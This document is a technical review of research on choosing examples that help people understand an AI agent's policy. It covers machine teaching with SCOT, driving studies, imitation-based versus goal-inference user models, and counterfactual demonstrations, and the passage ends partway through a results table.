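A viewer with a tolerance of τ = 1 rejects the third description after scene A but keeps the second, because half a metre is too small a difference for her to notice. Her belief in the true description is then 1/2. After scene B she rejects the second description too, and her belief rises to 1.

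For a probabilistic viewer with λ = 1, scene A gives the three descriptions weights of 1, e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, so she assigns the true description a probability of 1 / 1.66 ≈ 0.60. After both scenes, the total distances are 0, 2.5 and 3.4, the weights are 1, 0.08 and 0.03, and the probability rises to about 0.90.

A teacher that assumes exact inference would stop after scene A. The viewer with a tolerance could not tell whether the robot is trying to avoid puddles, and the probabilistic viewer would know only a little more. A teacher that allows for imprecision would also show scene B, where the remaining difference is easy to see.

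Huang and colleagues based the values of τ and λ on the reasoning that people would benefit from more than one or two examples, not on measurements of people. For each model, they tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the value that led the teacher to show the most distinct examples, provided the examples after the first raised the modelled belief by at least 0.1. The assumption that people need several examples is therefore built into their user models.

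### Machine teaching and the SCOT algorithm

*Machine teaching* is the problem of choosing the smallest set of examples that would lead a learner, whose way of learning is known, to a given conclusion. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) applies this to a learner that infers reward weights.

The learner can't recover the true weights exactly, because infinitely many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change what the agent does. So the learner only needs to find a set of weights that leads to the right policy. The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all reward weights under which that policy is optimal.

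To describe this set, let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later steps counting for slightly less. The Q-value of the action is then w·μ(s, a), where w is the vector of weights. If a is an optimal action in s and b is any other action, w must satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0$$

Each inequality of this kind restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The behavioural equivalence class is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. A demonstration supplies only the inequalities for the states the agent passes through, so it usually leaves a region larger than this class.

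Brown and Niekum work this out for a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is the top left square, the square next to it is grey, and the others are white. From the top right square, the agent goes down and around the grey square, crossing three extra white squares to avoid it. If later steps counted in full, this detour would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a grey square were at least three times that for a white one. With each step counting for 90% of the one before, the minimum ratio is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539. Two inequalities therefore describe the whole class: a white square's weight must be zero or below, and a grey square's weight must be no higher than 2.539 times the white one.

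A demonstration from a different starting square shows only that the grey square is no better than a white one, so the two could be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right shows both inequalities. Both demonstrations are accurate and show optimal behaviour, but the user can learn the whole policy only from the second.

The algorithm that finds such demonstrations is called Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT:

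1. Compute the agent's optimal policy and the expected feature totals μ.
2. List the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. Drop every inequality that follows from the others.
4. Generate trajectories from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one teaches.
5. Choose the trajectory that teaches the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

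Because the last step is greedy, the result may not be the smallest possible set. For a summary of fixed size, greedy selection covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best summary of that size could cover. Brown and Niekum give the same factor for covering everything, but in the worst case of that problem, greedy selection needs more demonstrations than the minimum by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of inequalities. Lage and colleagues adapted SCOT to a fixed size by stopping when the summary was full, or filling any leftover space with random trajectories.

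An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes measured progress by the volume of the region of weights that remained. When two actions are equally good, showing both confines the weights to a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops even though many different weights are still possible. Brown and Niekum compared this algorithm with SCOT on 20 random grids with eight features. The most thorough version of the earlier algorithm chose 8.45 state-action pairs on average, and a learner trained on them took a wrong action in 18.6% of states. SCOT chose 17.16 pairs, and the learner was wrong in 0.7% of states. SCOT also took about a second, compared with nearly three hours.

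The earlier algorithm showed too little because it overestimated what the learner already knew. SCOT could make a similar mistake with people, because its guarantee holds for a learner that makes exact inferences, discarding every set of weights under which the demonstrated action is not optimal. In the grid example, such a learner concludes from one detour that the penalty for a grey square is at least 2.539 times that for a white one, while a person would probably conclude only that the robot dislikes grey squares. Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on learning algorithms, not people.

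### The driving studies

Huang and colleagues tested people using a simulated car that drove on a three-lane road with one other vehicle, in any of 21,216 scenes. The car's reward depended on five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The weights on these features made the car fairly bold around other traffic.

Three kinds of scene were informative, each offering the car two strategies. It could merge in front of another vehicle or behind it, follow a vehicle ahead or pass it, and respond to a tailgater by speeding up or changing lanes. In most scenes, though, the car could reach its goal without dealing with the other vehicle.

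The first experiments used simulated viewers. The teacher that assumed exact inference chose a single scene, because every other set of weights would have produced an at least slightly different trajectory there. Eight random scenes taught the exact viewer just as well, because they also eliminated every wrong set of weights. If people inferred goals this exactly, the choice of examples in a summary would hardly matter, as long as there were a few. The examples chosen with the Euclidean distance worked reasonably well across the different simulated viewers.

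Of the 191 people recruited online for the first human study, the 161 who passed an attention check were kept. Each participant saw examples chosen for one of six user models, one with exact inference and five with approximate inference. (There are five approximate models because the threshold and probabilistic versions are identical when the distance is always zero or infinite.) Participants then tried to identify the car's trajectory in new scenes.

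People in the group given the threshold version with the Euclidean distance scored highest, and significantly higher than those in the exact-inference group (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The reward distance, the closest to standard inverse reinforcement learning, did worst of the three distance measures, although the overall effect of the distance measure was only marginal (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge a trajectory by how it looks rather than by how much reward it would earn.

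The number of examples in a summary had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03), so the best model probably didn't do better just because its summaries showed more examples. But the p-value of 0.025 overstates the evidence for that model, because the researchers picked the best of five models and then compared it with exact inference using the same data. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01.

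To test whether the method beats no teaching, they recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight random scenes. They generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of middling informativeness, to avoid an unusually good or bad draw. The best approximate model did better than the random scenes, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Exact inference, with its single example, seemed to do worse than the random scenes.

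The strategies people had seen seem to explain this, since seeing only one of a pair of opposite strategies misled them about the other. For each test scene, Huang and colleagues counted the examples that used the same strategy. If there were none, they used minus the number of examples that used the opposite strategy. This measure of helpful examples had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores.

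Goal inference does not easily explain why seeing only one strategy makes users' predictions worse. If a user is estimating the weights that define the car's goals, seeing it merge in front of another vehicle gives her evidence about how much room it tries to keep. That should usually help her predict when it will merge behind instead.

Huang and colleagues responded by adding a reward for variety to the teacher's objective:

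$$\max_{\text{scenes}} \; P(\theta^{*} \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) + c \times (\text{number of different strategies shown})$$

The factor c is 0 while new scenes still noticeably increase the user model's confidence in the true weights. After that it becomes 1, and the teacher adds the most informative scene for each missing strategy.

They tested this with 63 more people and kept 53 of them. Those who saw examples chosen by the best user model plus coverage did significantly better than those who had seen random scenes (p = 0.049). The researchers note that this result is not corrected for multiple tests, and it would not be significant after correction. Another group saw one random scene for each strategy, including two from the scenes that needed no interaction, and did not do significantly better than the original random group (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and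 the user model are both needed. But with groups this small, these two p-values are weak evidence that the user model made the difference.

The test may also have favoured coverage. It had one scene for each of the six strategies in the informative kinds of scene, so participants who had seen every strategy had seen something similar to each correct answer. They could have done well by matching manoeuvres, without knowing the car's weights. Huang and colleagues accept that goal inference alone doesn't explain how people generalised. They suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, as imitation models assume, or may first guess the strategy and then pick the most likely trajectory within it.

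### What the model takes for granted

The goal-inference model assumes that the agent acts almost optimally for its reward weights, which is not true of faulty agents. For example, the delivery robot crosses on red because its training never included a collision there, although its weights penalise collisions heavily. If the teacher works out the best trajectory from the weights, the summary will show the robot waiting at red lights, which it doesn't do. If the teacher uses the robot's real behaviour, the viewer will infer that the weights don't penalise collisions. She may then expect the robot to drive at pedestrians, even if it learned to stop for them.

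Some faults don't fit any set of weights. If the robot waits at red lights by day and crosses at night, and none of the features refers to darkness, an exact viewer will reject every candidate. A probabilistic viewer copes better but may dismiss the crossings as noise. Baker and colleagues found a similar tolerance in people, since their models fitted people's judgements best when the models allowed the alien some unexplained steps. This tolerance is sensible when interpreting people but risky when a robot has a systematic fault.

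The model also assumes that the viewer knows which features matter to the agent. Huang and colleagues leave the problem of agreeing on these features to future work. Users who have other features in mind need a different kind of user model.

A reward that is a weighted sum of features can still describe complicated goals, because a feature can be any function of the situation. But researchers have to include the right features. People can infer plans that the model doesn't capture, as with the alien that stopped somewhere on its way. Ho and Griffiths point out that the usual reward functions can't generally express a condition such as going to the goal only after finishing another task, although people readily infer such plans. People also explain behaviour by habits, rules, norms and emotions, which this type of model leaves out unless researchers add them.

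Using one model for all users is another simplification. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) criticise Huang and colleagues for looking for the single model that works best across all users. They propose that a robot consider several ways a person might learn and work out from her responses which one fits. They tested this only in simulation.

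Finally, the model treats the viewer as if she had come across the examples by chance. People draw stronger conclusions when they know that somebody chose the examples to be helpful. Ho and Griffiths give the example of teaching the even numbers. The sequence 2, 2, 2 is accurate but a poor lesson, and a learner who trusts the teacher can infer more from 2, 4, 6 than the numbers strictly imply. People also adjust their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) compared people who were only performing a task with people who were also trying to show an observer how it worked. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learned more from the second group.

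Brown and Niekum built a learner that uses this by looking for reward weights under which the demonstrations are both optimal and well chosen for teaching. In one example, an agent in a row of white squares, with an orange square at one end and a black one at the other, moves to the nearer end. An ordinary learner can't determine whether the agent prefers that end or went there only because it was nearer. The new learner infers that both ends are equally rewarding, because a good teacher would have demonstrated a preference by starting further from the end it preferred.

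A viewer who reasons like this also learns from what a summary leaves out, which can mislead them if the teacher meant nothing by the omission. This might partly explain why people who saw the car merge only in front decided that it always did so. They could reasonably have expected a helpful summary to include an example of the car merging behind if it sometimes did. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

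## Users modelled as copying from similar cases, and the cost of assuming the wrong model

Someone who has only seen a car merge in front of other vehicles, and expects it to do so every time, may be predicting from the most similar scene she has watched rather than from the car's goals. Lage and colleagues modelled this kind of user with imitation learning, which predicts an agent's action directly from its actions in similar states, without inferring a goal. They then tested what happens when a user who predicts from similar cases gets a summary made for one who infers goals, or the reverse, and which kind of user real people resemble.

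The two kinds of viewer need different examples. Suppose a summary shows the delivery robot making a long detour around a puddle. A viewer who infers goals learns how strongly the robot avoids puddles and can use that on any street, while a viewer who copies from similar cases learns only what the robot does when there is a large puddle ahead. To predict the rest of the route, the viewer who copies needs ordinary examples from many kinds of street, most of which would teach the other viewer little.

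### Why people might copy

Lage and colleagues draw on two ideas from psychology. One is exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978. It holds that people classify a new object by comparing it with particular ones they remember, rather than by applying a general rule. For example, a person recognises an animal as a dog because it looks like dogs she has met. The copying model treats the agent's actions as the categories, so the modelled user puts a patient in the "treat" category if the patient's blood tests resemble those of treated patients.

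The other idea comes from research on how people make their own decisions. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) distinguish a *model-based* system, which works out where each action would lead and how good that would be, from a *model-free* system, which relies on what has worked before in the same situation. A commuter uses the first to plan a way around a closed road and the second to turn left out of habit. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this research concerns people who learn by acting in the world themselves. Applying it to how people predict others further assumes that they do so in the same two ways.

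In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), participants learned by watching another player choose between slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and the other player knew which. Every machine displayed its chances of producing each colour. On a third of the trials, the participants chose for themselves.

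One of the three machines was always out of use, and the researchers varied which one, which let them distinguish the two strategies. A participant who copied would choose the side that the other player had recently chosen. A participant who inferred the other player's goal would choose the machine with the best chance of giving the colour that player seemed to want, even if it was on the other side. In the first group of 30 people, both strategies helped to predict choices (p < 0.0001 for each), and a preregistered replication with another 30 gave the same result.

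The experiment shows that people copy even when they could infer a goal instead. But its participants were choosing their own actions rather than predicting the other player's. Copying was also simpler here, because participants only had to repeat a recent choice, not find a similar case.

### How actions spread between similar states

Lage and colleagues model copying with a *Gaussian random field*, a standard method for labelling many items when only a few have known labels. It treats every state as a point in a network and links each pair of states, giving more weight to links between more similar states. The actions in the summary then spread along the links to the states outside the summary.

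Take a medical agent that either treats a patient or waits. Let f(s) be the score for "treat" in state s. If s is in the summary, f(s) is 1 if the agent treated and 0 if it waited. The score of any other state is the weighted average of the scores around it:

$$f(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')\, f(s')}{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')}$$

Here v(s, s′) is the weight of the link between s and another state s′. The model predicts "treat" if the score is above 0.5. If there are more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each one, counting that action as 1 and all the others as 0.

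Suppose the summary contains one patient whom the agent treated and one for whom it waited. Patient A is not in the summary. She has a link of weight 0.8 to the treated patient and one of 0.2 to the other, so her score is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.8$$

and the model predicts that the agent will treat her. Patient B is not in the summary either, and his only link is to patient A, with a weight of 0.5. His score must equal hers, so it is also 0.8. (Hers stays at 0.8, because averaging in an equal score changes nothing.)

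To build a summary, a program tries adding each remaining state-action pair in turn, recalculates the predictions, and counts how many would be wrong. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors, and repeats this until the summary is full:

$$(s,a)^{*} = \arg\min_{(s,a)} \sum_{(s',a')} \mathbf{1}\big[\,a' \neq \hat{\pi}^{+}(s')\,\big]$$

The sum is over the states not yet in the summary, and π̂⁺ is the reconstruction after adding (s, a). The published equation has = in place of ≠. As printed, it would select the worst example, but the surrounding text describes minimising errors.

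Suppose the agent waits for both A and B, so both predictions are wrong. If the program adds B, the score for A falls to 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.53, so the prediction for A is still "treat" and one error remains. If it adds A instead, the score for B falls to 0 and no errors remain, so the program adds A.

The method comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which items to have labelled and can only estimate how much each label will help. Here the program has access to the agent's action in every state, so it can count the errors exactly.

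However, the model assumes that the viewer knows about cases outside the summary. Before the program adds A to the summary, the prediction for B already depends on B's resemblance to A, a patient the viewer has never seen. The calculation uses all the agent's states and leaves out only their actions, while a person has only the summary and the case in front of her.

### What a mismatch costs in simulation

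Lage and colleagues tried both user models on three simulated tasks. In the gridworld, an agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid with five types of tile, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. The Pac-Man task has one ghost and one food pellet with walls on three sides. In the HIV task, the agent looks at six measurements from a patient and prescribes one of two drugs, both or neither.

For each task, Lage and colleagues made summaries with both a copying model and a goal-inference model of the user, using the SCOT algorithm for the goal-inference summaries. They then tested how well each model could reconstruct the policy from every summary, and averaged the results over 75 random restarts. When each model was given a summary made for it, the copying model was more accurate in the HIV and Pac-Man tasks. The goal-inference model was more accurate in the gridworld. They think this depends on how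 well each model can represent the policy. In the gridworld, the goal-inference model can represent it perfectly, while the copying model lacks spatial information.

Each model generally did much better with a summary made for it than with one made for the other, whichever model was better overall. There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the goal-inference model did about as well with the copying-based summary as with its own. In the HIV task, the copying model got many treatments wrong when it used a summary of four-step trajectories, but its reconstructed policy earned nearly as much reward as the real one. Many of its mistakes must have made little difference to the simulated patients, just as predicting the wrong branch at the flower bed made little difference in the delivery robot example.

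The summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people show the size of the loss most clearly. The copying-based summaries contained separate states, and the goal-based ones contained short trajectories. The table gives the share of unseen states in which each user model predicted the right action.

| Task and user model | Separate states | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, copying | 0.89 | 0.76 |
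| HIV, goal inference | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Gridworld, copying | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Gridworld, goal inference | 0.20 | 0.91 |

In the gridworld, which has five possible actions, the wrong summary left both models' accuracy close to the 0.20 expected from guessing. In the HIV task, it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points for the copying model and 47 for the goal-inference model. A designer who didn't know which kind of viewer to expect would therefore do better to show trajectories than separate states, because accuracy is 0.76 at worst with trajectories but could be 0.44 with separate states.

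Part of the loss may come from how the two models described each state rather than how they reasoned, because the descriptions differed in the gridworld and Pac-Man. In the gridworld, for example, the goal-inference model used only the type of tile the agent was on, while the copying model also used the neighbouring tiles. The models started from the same information only in the HIV task, where both used six measurements, but even there the goal-inference model grouped patients into 100 clusters. The simulations therefore don't separate the effect of how a viewer reasons from the effect of what the viewer notices.

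Some summaries work better than others when the assumed user model is wrong. In an earlier paper that used only simulations, Lage and colleagues found no such summaries in the gridworld, but the copying model did better with two-step trajectories than with longer ones in Pac-Man, and better with two or three steps than with four in the HIV task. This is probably because a summary can include more trajectories when they are shorter, which gives a viewer who copies a wider range of cases to match. Neither paper tried to choose examples that would suit both kinds of viewer.

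### Testing the models on people

For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one summary, of either the gridworld agent or the HIV agent. After three practice questions, they predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The summary stayed on screen throughout. Afterwards, participants described how they made their predictions. One researcher classified these answers as copying, goal inference or neither, and another checked the classifications.

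In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying from similar examples. One wrote that they chose by "the similarity of the blood tests levels" to the examples. Only one person described inferring a goal, which was to lower some measurements and raise others.

In the gridworld, 27% described inferring a goal, usually that the agent was heading for a blue square, and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify.

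The next table compares people's average scores with those of the user models on the same nine questions.

| | Separate states | Trajectories | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, copying model | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| HIV, goal-inference model | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| **HIV, people** | **0.45** | **0.33** | **0.25** |
| Gridworld, copying model | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld, goal-inference model | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
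| **Gridworld, people** | **0.38** | **0.37** | **0.20** |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with separate states than with trajectories (p < 0.001), as the copying model predicts. The difference was about one question in nine. In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24).

The models scored between 0.67 and 1.00 with summaries made for them, and people did much worse. In the gridworld, though, people did better than either model did with the wrong summary.

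The descriptions suggest that both results arose partly because people who copied looked for different kinds of similarity. In the HIV task, some compared the heights of the bars in each patient's chart and others compared the overall shape. Suppose a new patient's first three measurements are 2, 4 and 6. A past patient with 3, 4 and 5 has bars of similar height, while one with 4, 8 and 12 has a chart of the same shape. If those two past patients had different treatments, someone comparing heights and someone comparing shapes would make different predictions. In the gridworld, some people looked for tiles of the same colour, others for nearby tiles, and others for the direction in which most arrows pointed. Some referred to the agent's position on the screen, although the instructions explained that the agent went only by colour.

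### Does matching explain the result?

Lage and colleagues conclude that people in the HIV task mostly copied and that a summary made for copying therefore helped them. The first claim is well supported, because few participants showed any sign of goal inference and the 78% majority is too large for a few doubtful classifications to overturn.

The finding that people copy from similar cases may not apply to doctors. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements to stop participants from using what they already knew. One participant complained of not knowing whether a high bar was good or bad, and without that knowledge it is hardly possible to infer the agent's goal. A doctor would know which measurements ought to fall, and could consider whether the agent was trying to lower them. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar.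 Keeping the examples on screen next to the questions also made copying easy.

The second half, that the summary helped *because* it matched the way people reasoned, is much less certain. The study used only one summary of each kind per task. With 72 participants in the HIV task, the difference is unlikely to have come from who happened to see which summary, but another pair of summaries might not give the same result. The researchers had also picked these summaries, and the nine test states, because the simulations predicted a large gap. The copying model scored 13 points higher with separate states than with trajectories over all unseen states, but 34 points higher on the nine test states. People gained only 12 points on those nine states, so their gain across the whole policy could well be smaller.

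The two summaries also differed in ways unrelated to a user model. One showed 12 separate patients' charts, and the other showed four sequences of three charts. Successive charts in a sequence may look much alike, so the second summary may have offered fewer distinct cases to learn from. The human study had no condition with 12 randomly selected separate charts, which would have shown whether the copying model added anything beyond variety. The driving study by Huang and colleagues had a similar problem, because its user model produced a significant gain over random scenes only after they added a reward for variety.

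The gridworld offers a better test of matching, because people there used both strategies. In the study, people who described inferring a goal did no better with one summary than with the other, whereas the goal-inference model predicts that they would get every question right with trajectories and score only 0.22 with separate states. This counts against the mix of strategies as the explanation for the lack of an overall difference, even though the average scores would be similar if half the participants reasoned exactly like each model, at 0.50 with separate states and 0.56 with trajectories.

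Participants may not have needed carefully chosen trajectories, since several who saw only separate arrows still worked out that the agent was heading for blue squares and stopping there. A person can guess this from a few arrows if she assumes that the agent's behaviour depends mainly on one colour. The user model makes no such assumption and has to estimate a weight for every type of tile. *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a set of workshop slides, suggests adding such an assumption and using better measures of similarity in the copying model.

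People who described inferring a goal also scored far higher than those who described copying (0.66 compared with 0.27). This is the largest difference in the study, but it doesn't show that inferring goals made people more accurate. The researchers asked about strategy only after the test. Someone who had noticed the blue squares would naturally describe a goal, while someone who had looked for a goal and failed to find one might have resorted to copying. More attentive participants may also have scored higher and explained themselves better. The published averages imply that people whose answers were too vague to classify also scored about 0.27, so those who copied apparently did no better than people with no clear strategy.

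The self-reports are rough. One gridworld participant who looked for the colours that most arrows led to counts as inferring a goal, but another who looked for the colours the agent preferred to move towards counts as neither inferring a goal nor copying from similar cases. One answer in the HIV task was a sentence about deontological ethics. People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer, and someone who sees the agent's goal at once may still check it against the nearest example.

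The summary itself may also affect how people reason, which would complicate the whole approach. In the gridworld, a trajectory appears as a line of arrows leading somewhere, which is more likely than scattered arrows to make people wonder where the agent is going. Of the participants who saw trajectories and gave a classifiable answer, 12 described a goal and four described copying. Of those who saw separate states, eight described a goal and ten described copying. These counts come from the appendix, which lists 14 answers as copying, while the accuracy comparison used 11. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.09).

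If a summary's format affects how people reason from it, a designer can't first identify the user model M that describes a person and then choose the summary T to suit it, because M would depend on T. But the designer could choose a format that encourages the more accurate kind of reasoning. To test whether format has this effect, researchers would have to vary the format and the selection method separately, for instance by showing people trajectories that a program had chosen for a viewer who copies from similar cases.

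Despite these problems, the study shows that goal inference is not a safe default, since in at least one task hardly anyone described using it. It also shows that two accurate summaries of the same length can differ noticeably in how well they help people predict the same agent. A designer therefore has to test a summary on the people who will use it, because neither its accuracy nor its score in simulation guarantees that it will work.

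### People who do both

The slot-machine experiment suggests that one person can use both copying and goal inference, which Lage and colleagues treat as alternatives. Charpentier and colleagues compared nine models of their participants' choices. The best was an *arbitration* model, in which people rely more on whichever strategy currently gives more reliable predictions. In the first group, it correctly predicted 76.5% of choices by participants whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 67.8% for a model with goal inference alone.

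The researchers expected people to copy more when the other player's goal was hard to work out, and to infer goals more when the player's actions were erratic. They varied how hard the goal was to work out by changing the odds on the slot machines. On the easier machines, one colour had a 75% chance of coming up and the others had 20% and 5%. On the harder ones, the chances were 50%, 30% and 20%, so a single choice revealed less about which colour the player wanted. They report that people shifted between the strategies as predicted, and that the reliability of goal inference determined how much they used each one.

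This would explain why people copied in the HIV task and more often looked for a goal in the gridworld. Slides by Lage and colleagues show the same contrast more simply, with Pac-Man's reward written as a combination of pellets and ghosts and the HIV agent's reward as three question marks. The same reasoning might also explain why most people in Narayan's study focused on rewards and costs, since their examples would have made goal inference more reliable.

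A later study gave a similar task to more than 1,000 people online. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025) describes how the researchers sorted them into four groups, according to whether they mainly copied, mainly inferred goals, mixed the two, or did not seem to learn. So people differ in strategy even when the task is the same. Those who mainly inferred goals had the lowest average scores on a measure of autistic traits, and people with higher scores had less of a bias towards goal inference. The researchers fitted both an arbitration model and a simpler one that mixes the strategies in fixed proportions. In the simpler model, the probability that a viewer expects action a in state s would be

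$$P(a \mid s) = w\, P_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s) + (1-w)\, P_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s)$$

where w is the weight on goal inference. Consider again the viewer who must predict what the delivery robot will do at a crossing with no light and a car in the distance. If goal inference suggests that it will wait, copying suggests that it will go, and w is 0.6, she gives waiting a probability of 0.6. An arbitration model would also change w as she learned. After a few examples in which the robot's behaviour fitted no obvious goal, w would fall and she would lean more on similar cases.

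A summary for such a viewer would need both examples that make the goal clear and typical cases for her to copy. It might resemble the driving summaries in which Huang and colleagues combined informative scenes with variety.

Researchers have been slow to use mixed models when choosing summaries. The 2025 *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* still assumes a viewer who infers rewards. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, use a more flexible user model. Their viewer starts with a list of complete policies the robot might be following, such as doing the nearest job first, and gives less weight to those that don't fit the examples. The list could include policies that no simple goal would produce, but they generated it by shuffling the robot's reward weights among its features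 and computing the best policy for each arrangement, which gave 24 to 32 candidates per task. This model is a poor fit for a viewer who copies, because she predicts directly from the examples rather than narrowing down a list.

Qian and Unhelkar report that in simulation their method still improved users' knowledge when it had the wrong user model. That model was wrong about which policies the user had in mind, which is a smaller mistake than being wrong about whether she is comparing policies at all. The results therefore need not conflict with the steep losses in the gridworld, and they don't show that the method would still work under the larger mistake. A follow-up by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, in *PPS* (2024), keeps the list of candidate policies and leaves the comparison of different user models to future work.

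Their 2022 study also included a condition that needs no user model. Each of its 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, with 25 examples for each. For one robot, participants chose every example themselves by asking what it would do in a particular state. For another, the goal-inference method of Huang and colleagues chose all the examples. For the third, participants could combine their own choices with examples from Qian and Unhelkar's program. People predicted the robots' actions about as well when they chose every example themselves as when they had the program's help. They seemed to do worse with the goal-inference method alone, but the differences between the three conditions were not significant (p = 0.17). Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may be better than a user model at identifying what they have not yet understood.

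## Tracking one user's beliefs and correcting them

A program can test a user to find out what she has misunderstood, then choose further examples to correct the mistake. A summary fixed in advance can't do this. The program that builds it predicts how each example will change her beliefs and chooses the next one based on that prediction. If she draws a different conclusion from the first example than the program predicted, she will still see the planned second example, which may be too hard for her or reinforce her mistake.

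Much of the work on this problem comes from Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University, who model the user as inferring the agent's reward weights. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they started from the SCOT algorithm, which looks for the fewest demonstrations that would teach a perfect learner the agent's policy. They expected people to find such concentrated examples difficult, so they put easier ones first. They counted a demonstration as easy if it left many sets of reward weights possible (if its behavioural equivalence class was large).

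This ordering had no strong effect on how well people predicted the robot's behaviour. Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, which brings this work together, reports that people even rated the demonstrations that should have been the most informative as the least informative. Simpler pictures did help on difficult tests. Consecutive examples differed only in the detail that changed the robot's behaviour, such as one new patch of mud, and the program left out mud that made no difference. Lee argues that how much someone learns from a demonstration depends on what she already believes.

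### Examples that contradict the user's expectations

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) explain this with a delivery robot that moves around a grid. The robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 for mud. The user knows that both affect its score, but not by how much.

In the first demonstration, a patch of mud lies in the robot's way, and the robot takes two extra actions to go around it. A user who expected the robot to take the shortest path learns that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. She doesn't yet know whether it is 2 points or 200.

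In the second demonstration, going around two patches of mud would take four extra actions. She has seen the robot avoid mud once, so she may well expect it to do so again. Instead it drives straight through, because the mud penalty is equivalent to three actions and the detour would take four. She now knows that the penalty is at most four actions, so it must be between two and four.

This works only if the robot incurs the mud penalty once on the direct route, which would happen if the patches lay side by side across its path, so that it crossed one while the other made the detour longer. If the robot had to cross both and were penalised for each, it would lose 6 extra points by going direct, so it would take the detour.

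Both conclusions come from comparing the robot's route with the *counterfactual*, the route that the user expected. Let μ be the total of each feature along a route and w the robot's reward weights. Because the robot takes the best route for its weights,

$$w \cdot \big(\mu_{\text{robot's route}} - \mu_{\text{expected route}}\big) \ge 0$$

In the first scene, the robot's route takes two more actions than the expected route and crosses mud one fewer time. The inequality becomes 2w(action) − w(mud) ≥ 0, so if an action is worth −1, mud is worth −2 or less. In the second scene, the robot's route takes four fewer actions and crosses mud one more time, which gives w(mud) − 4w(action) ≥ 0, so mud is worth −4 or more.

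A user who already thinks that crossing mud is as bad as taking two and a half actions learns nothing from the second demonstration, because she expects the robot to drive through the mud and it does. The demonstration is worse for a user who took the first detour for an accident and still thinks that mud doesn't matter. She also expects the robot to drive through, so the demonstration confirms her mistake, even though it is accurate and was well chosen for the user the program modelled.

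Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which SCOT uses, instead compares the robot's route with routes that change one action and then follow the robot's real policy, which the user doesn't know. Such a route might avoid mud at first and go through it later. No set of weights in this task would produce that route, so a person is unlikely to have expected it. Comparing the robot's route with the wrong alternatives can make a demonstration look more or less informative than it is.

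The 2022 method therefore simulates what the user expects:

1. Start with every set of weights that she might believe in. In the experiment, these were all the sets in which actions have a cost.
2. Draw a sample of these beliefs.
3. For each possible demonstration, work out the route that a user with each sampled belief would expect, and the inequalities that follow from the contrast.
4. Show the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the remaining beliefs.
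5. Remove those beliefs and repeat until no demonstration would rule out any more.

An optional step introduces the features gradually. In the delivery task, the program first teaches the penalty for mud compared with the penalty for an action, then the value of recharging the battery, and finally the trade-offs among all three.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people, divided into four groups. Each person learned about a delivery robot, a robot that crossed two kinds of tile that carried a penalty, and one that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. The researchers named the features that mattered but disguised them as coloured shapes, and participants had to infer each feature's weight from five to seven demonstrations. In theory, every group's demonstrations left the same range of possible weights, so the groups received the same total information but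 differed in which examples they saw and in what order.

The table shows the share of test scenes in which participants predicted the best route. "One-action changes" is the earlier method, which uses the standard comparison.

| Basis for choosing examples | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | Together | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| One-action changes | Gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
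| User's expectations | Together | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
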